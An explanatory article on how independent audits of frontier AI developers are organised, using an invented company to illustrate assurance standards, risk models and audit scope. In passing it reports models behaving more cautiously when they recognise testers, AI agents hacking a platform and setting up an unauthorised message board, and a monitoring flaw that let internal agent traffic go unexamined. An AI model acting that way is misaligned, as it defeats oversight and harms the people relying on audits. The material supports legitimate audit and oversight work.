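# Organising and coordinating audits of AI systems by several specialists

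## What an AI assurance engagement is and why it needs several specialists

In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gathers evidence about a subject, assesses the subject against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others can rely on. The yearly audit of a company's accounts is a familiar example. In AI, the subject is usually a developer's safety practices, one of its models, or both, and most people call the work an AI audit.

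No single profession trains people for most of the work of auditing AI, as accountancy does for auditing accounts. Auditors of AI have to read the minutes of risk committees and interview their members. They also have to find out whether a model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and whether an intruder could copy the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. After release they have logs to read, often far more than a person can get through. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) lists the skills an AI audit needs: audit theory, knowledge of the client's industry, general IT experience, deep technical knowledge of AI, and ethical, cultural, legal and regulatory expertise. According to the paper, one person is unlikely to have them all, so in practice teams will do the work.

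### The parts of an engagement

The vocabulary of AI assurance comes from accountancy. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015) is a national edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, and its terms apply to AI with little change. Every engagement under the standard has at least three parties: a responsible party, a practitioner and the intended users of the report.

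Marlpit, an invented developer, sells the public an agent that carries out computer tasks for subscribers. It also supplies a pharmaceutical company with a version whose biology filters it has loosened so that the customer's scientists can do their work. Marlpit's own researchers use a more capable model that the public has never had access to. The audit firm leading the engagement has people who can review governance but nobody who can test models or break into networks, so it brings in three specialist firms, one each for model evaluation, biosecurity and information security.

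Marlpit is the responsible party, because its management answers for the systems. The lead firm is the practitioner. The users might include a state attorney general, the pharmaceutical customer and members of the public who read the report. ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, explains that at least one user must be someone other than the responsible party. A report that Marlpit's managers commissioned only for themselves would fall outside the definition.

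The subject of an audit can be separated from the information about it. Here the subject is how Marlpit actually controls the risk that its models help someone make a biological weapon, and the information includes Marlpit's public statement that it followed its safety framework last year. An auditor who checks a statement the company has prepared carries out an attestation engagement, and an auditor who does the measuring carries out a direct engagement. An AI audit can easily contain some of both. The lead checks Marlpit's statement against its records, while the model evaluators produce new measurements.

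Criteria are the standards, laws or commitments against which the practitioner measures the subject. ISAE 3000 requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, where "reliable" means that different practitioners in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. If an AI developer promises only "appropriate safeguards", an auditor has nothing specific to check, but an auditor can check a promise to hold back any model that answers more than 1% of a fixed set of dangerous biology questions.

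Under the standard, evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and it will ordinarily be "persuasive rather than conclusive". The practitioner then gives a conclusion in a written report. Engagements differ in how confident that conclusion can be, and the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and others proposed in January 2026 divide the range into four steps.

### Evaluations, certificates and internal audits

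The IAASB (2021), the board that writes the international auditing standards, tells practitioners not to use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in reports on other kinds of work, since readers may mistake them for assurance reports. People in AI have used these terms much more loosely. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, argues that vague terms let companies carry out superficial checks that look rigorous but ignore real risks.

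An evaluation measures how a system behaves, and it may not conclude whether a company has met a criterion. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the model was supposedly talking to. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the models adapted their behaviour. The effects were small on average, but answers to AI lab employees tended to be more cautious. The finding is useful, but it does not establish whether any company met a criterion. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has made the same distinction about its own work. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it describes its early work with GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and asks readers not to consider either model "audited".

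A certification body checks an organisation against a fixed standard and either issues a certificate or does not. One example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A customer who sees that certificate learns that the company runs a defined process for managing AI, but little about whether a particular model is dangerous. Certification also rests on audit work, so the difference is mainly in what the reader receives at the end.

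An internal audit function is part of the company it examines. At Marlpit, internal auditors might check whether release managers collected every sign-off before a launch and report any gaps to the board. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes something similar for research. Auditors would follow an organisation's research as it happens, pick contributions to examine, and write up each one, with consequences that last until the researchers fix any problem. ISAE 3000 requires outside practitioners to ask whether an internal audit function exists and what its main findings were.

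### Why the question is practical now

Until recently, a developer could treat an outside audit as optional. On 29 September 2026, the White House unveiled an executive order and an accord with the AI industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and it includes no dates.

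The six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed dates on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. As of 6 December the pledges were still voluntary and there was no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract before any audit work was done.

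Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must have an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties for violating the Act at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor must describe whether the developer complied with the part of the Act on frontier AI frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), such a framework must address assessment of catastrophic risks, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using frontier models internally. A firm of one profession could not audit all of these. Because the list includes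 internal use, the audit would also cover Marlpit's unreleased model.

Still, the Illinois audit measures companies against their own promises, which Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, calls a fairly light touch. Two pending bills would require more. The federal FRONTIER Act, which is unlikely to pass in this Congress, would have auditors assess whether the largest developers' practices are good enough. A Massachusetts bill would supplement a yearly compliance audit with independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. California has decided to regulate the auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that the state has a new registry and that anyone not on it is banned from offering or conducting an AI audit.

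Irwin reports that too few people have the skills for a regime as demanding as the Massachusetts one. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related questions about internal governance.

### Three kinds of evidence and the people who produce them

A governance review examines documents, decisions, records and staff accounts to see how a company manages risk. Auditors, lawyers and compliance or risk specialists are trained to do this. At Marlpit they could establish that the release committee met, saw the biology test results and delayed the launch, but not whether the results were right. Documents are also a poor substitute for access to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who works on existential risk and says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents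 are no more useful to an auditor than none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

A technical evaluation tests the model or the system around it, through capability tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and checks of safeguards. Machine-learning researchers and engineers do most of this, but they soon need expertise they lack. An engineer can count how often Marlpit's agent answers a question about growing a virus, but only a virologist can judge whether the answer would work in a laboratory. Security testing requires different training again. Designing the test also takes skill, because the Transluce result suggests that a tester whom the model takes for a lab employee may see more caution than an ordinary subscriber would. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised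 the person, but that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this.

Post-deployment monitoring supplies evidence from a system in use, such as logs, incident reports and automated alerts when something changes. Security analysts, incident investigators and data engineers know how to handle this evidence, but there can be a lot of it. In 2026, METR investigated an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It had about 1,300 transcripts to work through, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), plus about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's small team gave much of the reading to AI and spent roughly $400,000 on it. The team still had doubts about whether the AI had reported accurately. So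 a specialist in this kind of evidence now also needs to know how to check an AI assistant's work.

These trades overlap, and some questions need two specialists to work together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on AI audits involving several parties, cites a radiology case in which a radiologist and a data scientist have to spend hours together reading every case where the AI failed. Of the documents in the review, 65.5% describe joint audits, with an average of three auditor roles per document, and 44.8% involve domain experts. These figures describe what people have written about, so they are not evidence that joint audits catch more problems.

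### Must the audit team mirror the developer?

Chiodo sets a stricter requirement for the audit team than the accountants do. In Krywko's article (*Scientific American*, 17 September 2026), he argues that every role on the development team needs an auditor with matching expertise. Without one, he says, "that role can't be audited".

Specialists make mistakes that only people with similar training would notice. An auditor without that training has to accept the specialist's own account of the work instead of auditing it. This argument seems right as far as it goes. If nobody on the audit side can read Marlpit's filter code, the audit has not covered that code, even if the report implies that it has.

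The audit team needs counterparts only for the roles in the audited organisation that bear on the claim being checked. The international standards call for a team that is collectively competent, with outside experts where the engagement requires them. One of the IAASB's examples is the estimation of oil and gas reserves. An auditor of an oil company's accounts may well hire someone who can estimate reserves, because the accounts depend on that number, but has no reason to hire a counterpart for the cook on the rig. To identify the relevant roles, the lead can ask whose mistake or dishonesty would make each claim false.

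Suppose the claim is that Marlpit followed its published framework last year for biological misuse and theft of model weights. A first attempt might look like this.

| Role at Marlpit | How its work could make the claim false | Who can judge that work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Biology tests are too easy, so a risky model passes | Model evaluation and biosecurity firms |
| Filter engineer | The loosened biology filters reach the public agent | Model evaluation firm |
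| Infrastructure engineer | Too many staff accounts can copy the internal model's weights | Information security firm |
| Release manager | A launch goes ahead without the promised sign-off | Lead firm's governance reviewers |
| Billing engineer | No way found | Nobody |
| Interface designer | No way found | Nobody |

Only four of the six roles need a match, which helps when qualified people are scarce. But the row for the billing engineer shows where Chiodo has a point. Suppose that Marlpit's billing system also decides which accounts receive the pharmaceutical version. A billing fault could then give anyone with a credit card access to the loosened filters, and a lead firm that had never looked at the billing code would have no reason to suspect it. Deciding that a role is irrelevant takes some knowledge of the role. It is therefore sensible to have the specialists help draw up the list,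 and to reopen it when new evidence conflicts with it. ISAE 3000 already requires something similar in its more demanding engagements, where practitioners must revise their risk assessment and planned procedures if new evidence contradicts the old.

Mirroring Marlpit's staff would also leave gaps in the audit team. Marlpit may employ no biosecurity specialist, in which case the audit team would lack one too. No development role comes with assurance skills, the planning and weighing of evidence that the standard treats as distinct from subject expertise. The team would also lack users, although end-users take a leading part in the audit in 39.7% of the documents in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*.

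The wider the claim being audited, the more closely a team should follow Chiodo's rule. He was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to place outside evaluators inside frontier companies, partly to confirm that a promised slowdown in AI development was real. Almost anyone on a technical team might speed up a model's development, so nearly every technical role matters to that claim and role-for-role matching is about right. Such matching also suits the audits proposed in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which expects auditors to be as technically qualified as subject experts. A smaller team can support a much narrower claim, such as compliance with a framework on two risks.

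The lead may also find nobody to fill a role that plainly matters. If no biosecurity firm is free, ISAE 3000 does not let the lead accept the Marlpit engagement as planned, because the team would lack the competence for it. The lead could offer to audit only the protection of the weights, since an engagement may cover one part of a larger subject. It would then have to consider whether the report would still meet its users' needs, and it would not help a reader worried about biological weapons.

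## What a level of assurance means

Even a careful audit can reach the wrong conclusion, because auditors never see everything. A level of assurance is how confident they claim to be in their conclusion, given the work they did. Accountants use two levels, limited and reasonable. The scale that Brundage and others proposed for frontier AI has four, which do not correspond exactly to the accountants' two.

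### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 defines reasonable and limited assurance by how much risk of a wrong conclusion remains after the practitioner's work. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to "an acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion differently to reflect this.

Suppose the lead firm is reporting on Marlpit's statement that it followed its safety framework last year. With reasonable assurance, the lead gives a positive opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects, meaning any errors are too small to change a reader's decision. With limited assurance, the lead reports only that, based on the work done, nothing has come to its attention to make it believe the statement is materially wrong.

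A firm that spent one afternoon reading minutes could truthfully use the limited assurance wording and report that nothing had come to its attention. ISAE 3000 rules out that extreme by requiring limited assurance to be meaningful, so it must raise users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Limited assurance covers everything between that minimum and reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, which is why the practitioner has to include a summary of the procedures. Readers should probably look at that summary before the conclusion.

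The two levels also call for different kinds of work. For limited assurance, the lead might rely mostly on asking Marlpit's release managers how they approve launches. It could also compare quarterly totals of launches and sign-offs, then look at a few launches in detail. For reasonable assurance, it would use monthly figures and check that they were reliable, examine more launches, and test whether the release software blocks any launch that lacks a sign-off. It would also want evidence from outside the company, such as a cloud provider's record of which model was running on which day.

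The choice between the levels depends partly on the consequences of a wrong conclusion. Under ISAE 3000, the worse those consequences would be for users, the more assurance they need for it to be meaningful, and sometimes only reasonable assurance is enough. This favours reasonable assurance for a claim about biological weapons, if the lead can get the evidence. The standard also allows separate conclusions at different levels, so the lead could give reasonable assurance on the protection of Marlpit's weights and limited assurance on biological misuse, provided that the report clearly separates the two conclusions.

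Audit criteria must be specific even when the level of assurance is lower. If a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is too vague to audit with reasonable assurance, it is also too vague to audit with limited assurance.

### High confidence in a bad finding

The level of assurance describes how strongly the auditors' evidence supports a finding about the company, whether the finding is good or bad. Suppose the information security firm, on its second day at Marlpit, uses an ordinary staff account to copy the internal model's weights to an outside machine. The firm can now be almost certain that the protection is poor. If it had instead tried two attacks and both had failed, its finding would be more favourable to Marlpit, but it would be much less confident in that finding.

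Accountants word their conclusions differently depending on whether they found a misstatement or lacked evidence. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who finds a material misstatement gives an adverse conclusion, or a qualified one ("except for" the problem) if the effects are more contained. A practitioner who could not get the evidence needed gives a qualified conclusion or disclaims a conclusion. If both happen, the report must describe both.

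*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) combines the two questions in one four-step rating. The lowest step means that the auditors had inadequate access, and the second that they had adequate access and found the system below baseline industry expectations. Auditors rate each stage of the AI lifecycle, and if any stage gets the lowest rating, so does the system overall. This seems like a mistake. If auditors established that Marlpit's testing was inadequate but could not see its training records, the overall rating would be "inadequate access". The stage ratings would still show the failure, but a company with one bad result would have some reason to deny access to another stage.

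If Marlpit admits in its statement that staff could copy the weights, the statement is accurate but the protection is still bad. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner must then give a qualified or adverse conclusion about the protection itself. If the terms of the engagement specifically require a conclusion about the statement, the practitioner can give a clean one but must add a paragraph pointing readers to the admission.

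### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the chance that the auditors give a favourable conclusion when a material problem exists. ISAE 3000 calls this engagement risk and breaks it into three components, which auditors commonly write as a product:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material problem arises, leaving aside the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls fail to prevent the problem, or to catch and correct it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditors' procedures then miss it. The auditors directly influence only detection risk, so they estimate the other two and work out how much detection risk they can accept.

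For the claim that no public release at Marlpit broke the framework's rules on biology, the lead judges inherent risk to be 0.8, because each new model contains more biological knowledge than the last and the launches are hurried. It judges control risk to be 0.5. For an audit risk of 5%, detection risk may be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 0.125. For an audit risk of 20%, it may be as high as 0.5.

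Among 1,000 companies just like Marlpit, a problem would arise at 800 and get past the company's controls at 400. Auditors working to the 5% target would miss it at 50 of those 400 companies, and auditors working to the 20% target would miss it at 200. The second group can do much less work because it needs to catch only half of the problems that reach it.

These percentages are shares of all 1,000 companies, but someone reading a favourable report wants to know how likely that report is to be wrong. If auditors never fail a sound company, then at the 5% target they clear 650 companies, of which 600 are sound and 50 are not, so about 7.7% of favourable reports are wrong. At the 20% target they clear 800 companies, and 25% of favourable reports are wrong. The reader's risk is higher than the target in both cases, and the gap grows as problems become more common.

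### Where the numbers come from

The values 0.8 and 0.5 are only illustrative. ISAE 3000 treats the assessment of these risks as a matter of professional judgment, not one "capable of precise measurement", and says that a level of assurance is "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification". So 5% and 20% help show how the model works, but they are not official definitions of reasonable and limited assurance.

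The problem is worse in AI, because to estimate inherent risk from experience the lead would want a large set of past launches where somebody later established the truth, and there have been few frontier model launches of any kind. Control risk is also easy to misjudge from outside. If the lead plans for a detection risk of 0.125 and Marlpit's control risk turns out to be 0.9 instead of 0.5, audit risk is 9%, nearly double the target.

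Detection risk looks more promising, since testers can measure how often their methods catch known problems. But in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) show that a method can do much worse on new kinds of problem than on the kind it was developed on. They trained small neural networks to detect lies by four openly available language models. Each detector's score was the chance that it ranked a random lie above a random honest answer, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With the most data and full access to the models' internals, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. For one new kind, where a model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the scores for two of the models fell to 0.49 and 0.47.

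An evaluation firm that measured its miss rate on familiar tricks could make the same mistake at Marlpit, and the error would probably make its miss rate look lower than it is.

Another difficulty with multiplying the terms is that detection risk applies only to problems that escaped the company's controls, and those may be harder than average to find. Marlpit's staff and the outside evaluators may well use similar tests. If the model behaves more cautiously whenever it recognises a tester, both groups will miss the same problems. Suppose the outside firm misses 12.5% of problems in general but 40% of those that got past Marlpit's tests. Audit risk is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%.

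Chiodo told Krywko that his remedy is to sample the model when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt was not convinced by having people evaluate a random sample of interactions, because this does not let auditors anticipate new problems. He said of models that adapt to the person asking, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Researchers do not know enough for an auditor to put one firm number on detection risk in this situation.

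The model is still useful for planning. It makes clear that weak controls call for more outside testing, and the lead can run it over a range of guesses. If inherent risk at Marlpit lies between 0.6 and 1 and control risk between 0.3 and 0.9, then the detection risk allowed under a 5% target runs from about 0.28 down to 0.06. For a claim where a mistake could kill people, the lead should plan for the bottom of that range. (The formula also leaves out abstraction errors, in which a correct finding about one part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole.)

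### How EU law uses reasonable assurance

The EU already requires a specified level of assurance in some audits of complicated technical systems. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must have an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for those audits and requires reasonable assurance, which it defines as "high but not absolute".

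For each legal obligation, the auditors reach a conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative. All three require reasonable assurance, so an auditor needs good evidence to fail a platform as well as to pass one. A negative conclusion on any legal obligation makes the overall opinion on those obligations negative. Auditors who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why in the report. The regulation's definition of audit risk covers any incorrect opinion, while ISAE 3000's definition leaves out opinions that wrongly fail a platform.

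The auditors must analyse audit risk separately for each obligation before they carry out any procedures. They consider inherent, control and detection risks, and update the analysis when new evidence materially changes it. They include the analysis in the audit report, where others can check it. The European Commission set no percentage for acceptable audit risk.

The analysis affects how auditors test a system. If a platform uses a large language model in a chat feature, for instance, the auditors should first assess the platform's own controls and then choose tests based on how robust those controls are. If the controls are weak or inconclusive, the auditors should combine several methods, such as studying logs and running tests in a simulated environment. They must also justify the size of any sample.

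A high level of assurance does not make up for lenient criteria, though. The auditors base their criteria on benchmarks that the platform itself supplies. If they think a platform meets its benchmarks but have remarks about the benchmarks themselves, their conclusion is "positive with comments". A reader who stops at "positive" could easily miss the comments, which are more informative.

The White House accord with AI companies is much looser. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the complaint seems fair.

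### The four AI Assurance Levels

The paper that accompanied AVERI's launch in January 2026 sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from limited assurance at AAL-1 to very high assurance at AAL-4. AVERI is a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, co-founded it and wrote the paper with more than 30 others (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

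*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarises the time and access that each level requires, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes the work expected at AAL-2 and above. Neither fully lists what an audit at each level would miss, but readers can infer much of it from what the higher levels add.

| Level | Duration | Access | Work | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
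| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Limited non-public information | Some third-party testing, similar to the external evaluations that labs already commission | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | More internal information, including staff interviews | Review of governance, risk management, security and safety processes, plus systems | Deliberate deception by a company that has prepared for the audit |
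| AAL-3 | Years | Nearly all internal information | The same areas over a much longer period | Deception that depends on the little the company still withholds |
| AAL-4 | Persistent, over years | All internal information | Continuing audit that aims to detect deception | Problems that neither side knows how to look for |

Kahn describes AAL-4 as "treaty grade", meaning governments could rely on it for international agreements on AI safety. Few of Marlpit's customers would need that. The pharmaceutical company might accept AAL-1 for a tool its own scientists supervise. But a state attorney general who suspects that Marlpit ignored its framework would learn little from an audit below AAL-2.

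*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* identifies another possible gap. It calls the AAL-2 requirements the most expansive audit scope in the literature, but finds no existing proposal to audit whether staff understand what they are building. Interviews at AAL-2 are meant to establish how processes work in practice. An engineer at Marlpit could describe the approval process perfectly without knowing what the AI-written filter code does.

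Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" of auditors might combine people from an existing audit firm, a penetration-testing firm (which breaks into networks with the owner's permission), an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university. He expects existing firms or start-ups to do most of the auditing, since AVERI wants to stay a think tank that runs a few pilots.

Cost rises steeply with the level because the work takes much longer. Suppose Marlpit's audit needs eight people full time. Three weeks at AAL-1 would take 24 person-weeks, six months at AAL-2 would take 208, and two years at AAL-3 would take 832, about 35 times as much as AAL-1. AAL-4 would take 416 person-weeks every year, with no obvious end. Computing can also add a lot to the cost, as it did for METR in the Hugging Face investigation.

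The paper urges developers of the most advanced systems to seek AAL-1 audits immediately and to receive AAL-2 audits within a year (by about January 2027). With a month to go, no developer or auditor seems to have publicly declared an audit at AAL-2 or above. An auditor who signs a contract on 31 December under the White House accord could not finish in time, because the work takes months.

The most ambitious outside assessments of 2026 were short by this measure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which METR calls a pilot, covers the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window for all four companies was four weeks, which is closer to the duration of AAL-1 than of AAL-2.

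The Hugging Face investigation is harder to assign to a single level, because its duration falls short of AAL-1 while some of its access goes beyond it. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. However, they saw internal transcripts that an ordinary external evaluator would never see.

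### Does a higher level mean fewer mistakes?

The AALs rank audits by what goes into them, mainly time and access. Nobody has measured how often auditors at each level reach the wrong conclusion. It is reasonable to expect fewer mistakes at higher levels, but the size of the improvement is unknown and may vary with the kind of claim.

Goyal and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this. They varied three resources (access to a model's internals, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's detection network) and measured how well simulated audits performed, but they did not test the AALs themselves.

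In one task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and estimated how differently each one treated two groups of people. Extra access reduced the error of the estimates by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detection network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the unfairness is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which everybody can see. For a claim like this, an auditor might do better to ask for more queries than for a higher level of access.

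Access mattered far more in the second task, where a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final predictions scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries it made and however large its network. Each deeper kind of access improved the score, except access to the model's middle layer. If Marlpit might be swapping answers, no amount of outside testing will show whether it is.

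The lie-detection task fell in between. Access to the layer nearest the model's output raised the detectors' scores by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no layers. With only the text of the replies, scores ranged from 0.78 for one model to 0.91 for another, so the same access may be adequate for auditing one developer's model but not another's.

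More access made the detectors worse on some new kinds of lie. The researchers suspect that the extra information fit the detectors too closely to the lies they had trained on. I don't think this is a reason to deny access, since a human auditor can ignore unhelpful information.

 

These experiments used neural networks as auditors, and "access" meant access to a model's internals. Under the AALs, access also includes documents and interviews, which no one has tested in this way. Goyal and colleagues cite one encouraging result from human auditors. In an auditing game, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

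Audits with the same grade can differ widely, as another graded scale shows. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) rates audits of AI agents on the three matters in its title and takes the lowest rating as the overall grade. In simulations, the grade accounted for 77% of the variance in worst-case assurance, but audits with the same grade could differ by up to 51.6 points. The paper therefore recommends reporting the three ratings separately and treating the grade as a summary. It also warns that the simulation "validates the model, not the world". The same practice would suit the AALs. Beside the level, Marlpit's auditors could state how long they worked, whom they interviewed and what the company withheld.

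The AAL paper acknowledges that work at AAL-1, the lowest level, would not count as an audit under some standards used elsewhere. Under ISAE 3000, for example, a few weeks of testing without suitable criteria and a written conclusion would not be an assurance engagement, even a limited one, even if it produced good measurements. So "limited assurance" at AAL-1 may mean less than it does when an accountant uses the term.

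In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the paper offers "only a vision" and that actual auditing standards need much more detail. He describes AEF-1, an existing voluntary checklist for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, as an early "bronze standard", and wants a more demanding "gold standard" to follow. AVERI plans pilot audits. He also worries that auditors will produce many low-quality audits to meet unrealistic deadlines. These are sensible replies to the charge that the scale is vague, but they do not supply the missing error rates. Starting with modest audits is still probably better than waiting for perfect ones.

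A trusted third party could begin to measure those rates by planting problems. Suppose it hid ten breaches of the framework in copies of Marlpit's records and models, and an AAL-1 team found four while an AAL-2 team found seven. The detection risks for those breaches would be 0.6 and 0.3. With the earlier guesses for inherent and control risk, audit risk would be 24% at AAL-1 and 12% at AAL-2, so only the AAL-2 team would meet the 20% target and neither would meet the 5% target. Ten breaches are too few for precise figures, and the third party can plant only the kinds of breach it has thought of.

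## How the scope of an audit is set

The scope of an audit is what its conclusion is about. The lead and the company set it by choosing an entity, the systems and versions to include, the risks, the period and the criteria. Scope differs from coverage, which is how much of the scope the auditors then examine.

Any of these choices can change the result. Suppose a subsidiary owns the research computers that hold Marlpit's model weights. If the contract names only the parent company, the auditors could report that the weights are well protected without visiting the building where they are stored. Marlpit released four versions of its public agent last year, and a clean result for one may not hold for the next. If it loosened its safety framework in June, a launch in May might have broken the old rules but would pass under the new ones, so the criteria also need to specify the date of the framework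 they use.

A usable scope for Marlpit fits in a few lines. It covers the parent company and the research subsidiary; all four versions of the public agent, the pharmaceutical version and the internal model; the risks of biological misuse and theft of weights; the period from 1 January to 31 December; and the framework as it stood on each day of that year. Readers can tell from this that the auditors did not examine, for example, whether the agent helps fraudsters.

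Many real audits have a much narrower scope. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's own alignment evaluations, to learn how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by gaming the measure instead of doing the task). Someone who heard only that Transluce had assessed OpenAI would probably assume the scope was much broader.

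OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A developer knows its systems and can reasonably suggest where to look, but it has little reason to volunteer its weakest area. The lead should therefore compare any scope a developer proposes with what the report's users need to know.

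### A model, a system or a company

Auditors can take a single model as their unit, or a deployed system, or the whole company.

| Unit | At Marlpit | What the auditors can learn | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | The model behind the public agent, without its filters | What the model is able to do | Filters, user accounts, staff decisions |
| One deployed system | The public agent with its filters, tools and accounts | What a subscriber can get it to do | The pharmaceutical version and the internal model |
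| The whole company | All three systems, the computers that run them and the people in charge | Whether Marlpit controls the chosen risks | What customers and suppliers do on their own premises |

A single model is the smallest unit to audit, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates model-level audits high on cost and on friction with releases, because they need scarce specialists and may delay a launch. Their findings also go out of date quickly as people discover new ways round a model's safeguards. The paper rates audits of the surrounding systems medium on cost, friction and how quickly findings go out of date, and audits of governance low on all three. An audit that combines the levels has the highest total cost, although the specialists can reduce it somewhat by planning together and sharing evidence.

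These ratings are the researchers' judgements about internal audits, not measurements. If they roughly hold for outside audits too, Marlpit would save less than it expects by limiting the work to one model, because it would still pay for the most expensive part.

An audit of one model also misses a lot. Gomez and colleagues point out that controls on a model's behaviour don't stop someone stealing its weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside testers have often received only the final checkpoint, the version of the model that training ends with. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that tests of that checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

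A post in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* proposes auditing the training run. Auditors would examine intermediate checkpoints, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. The audit would still cover a single model, but it would include that model's history.

### Four ways to be wrong about the whole

In their paper on assurance levels, Brundage and others argue for auditing the whole company. They base much of their case on four kinds of abstraction error, in which a correct finding about one part misleads people about the whole.

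Portfolio blindness means judging a company by the products that the auditors happened to see. If the auditors tested Marlpit's public agent thoroughly and found it sound, readers might assume that Marlpit as a whole is sound. Suppose the auditors are 95% sure that the public agent is sound but have only a hunch, say 70%, about each of the other two systems. If the three are independent, the chance that all are sound is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 47%. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 35% to 70%. Testing the public agent until the auditors were 99% sure would raise the 47% only to 49%, so the next week of work would be better spent on the other two systems.

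Configuration drift means that the version in use differs from the one the auditors tested. The evaluation firm tests Marlpit's agent in March, when its filter blocks any answer with a danger score above 0.3. In April biology students complain about refusals, and an engineer raises the threshold to 0.6. The March result is still correct for the configuration tested, but no subscriber uses that configuration now. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how much a small setting can matter. METR found a flaw inside Anthropic where changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads from its surroundings) caused the company's systems to misclassify traffic from internal AI agents, and monitors then became much less likely to look at it.

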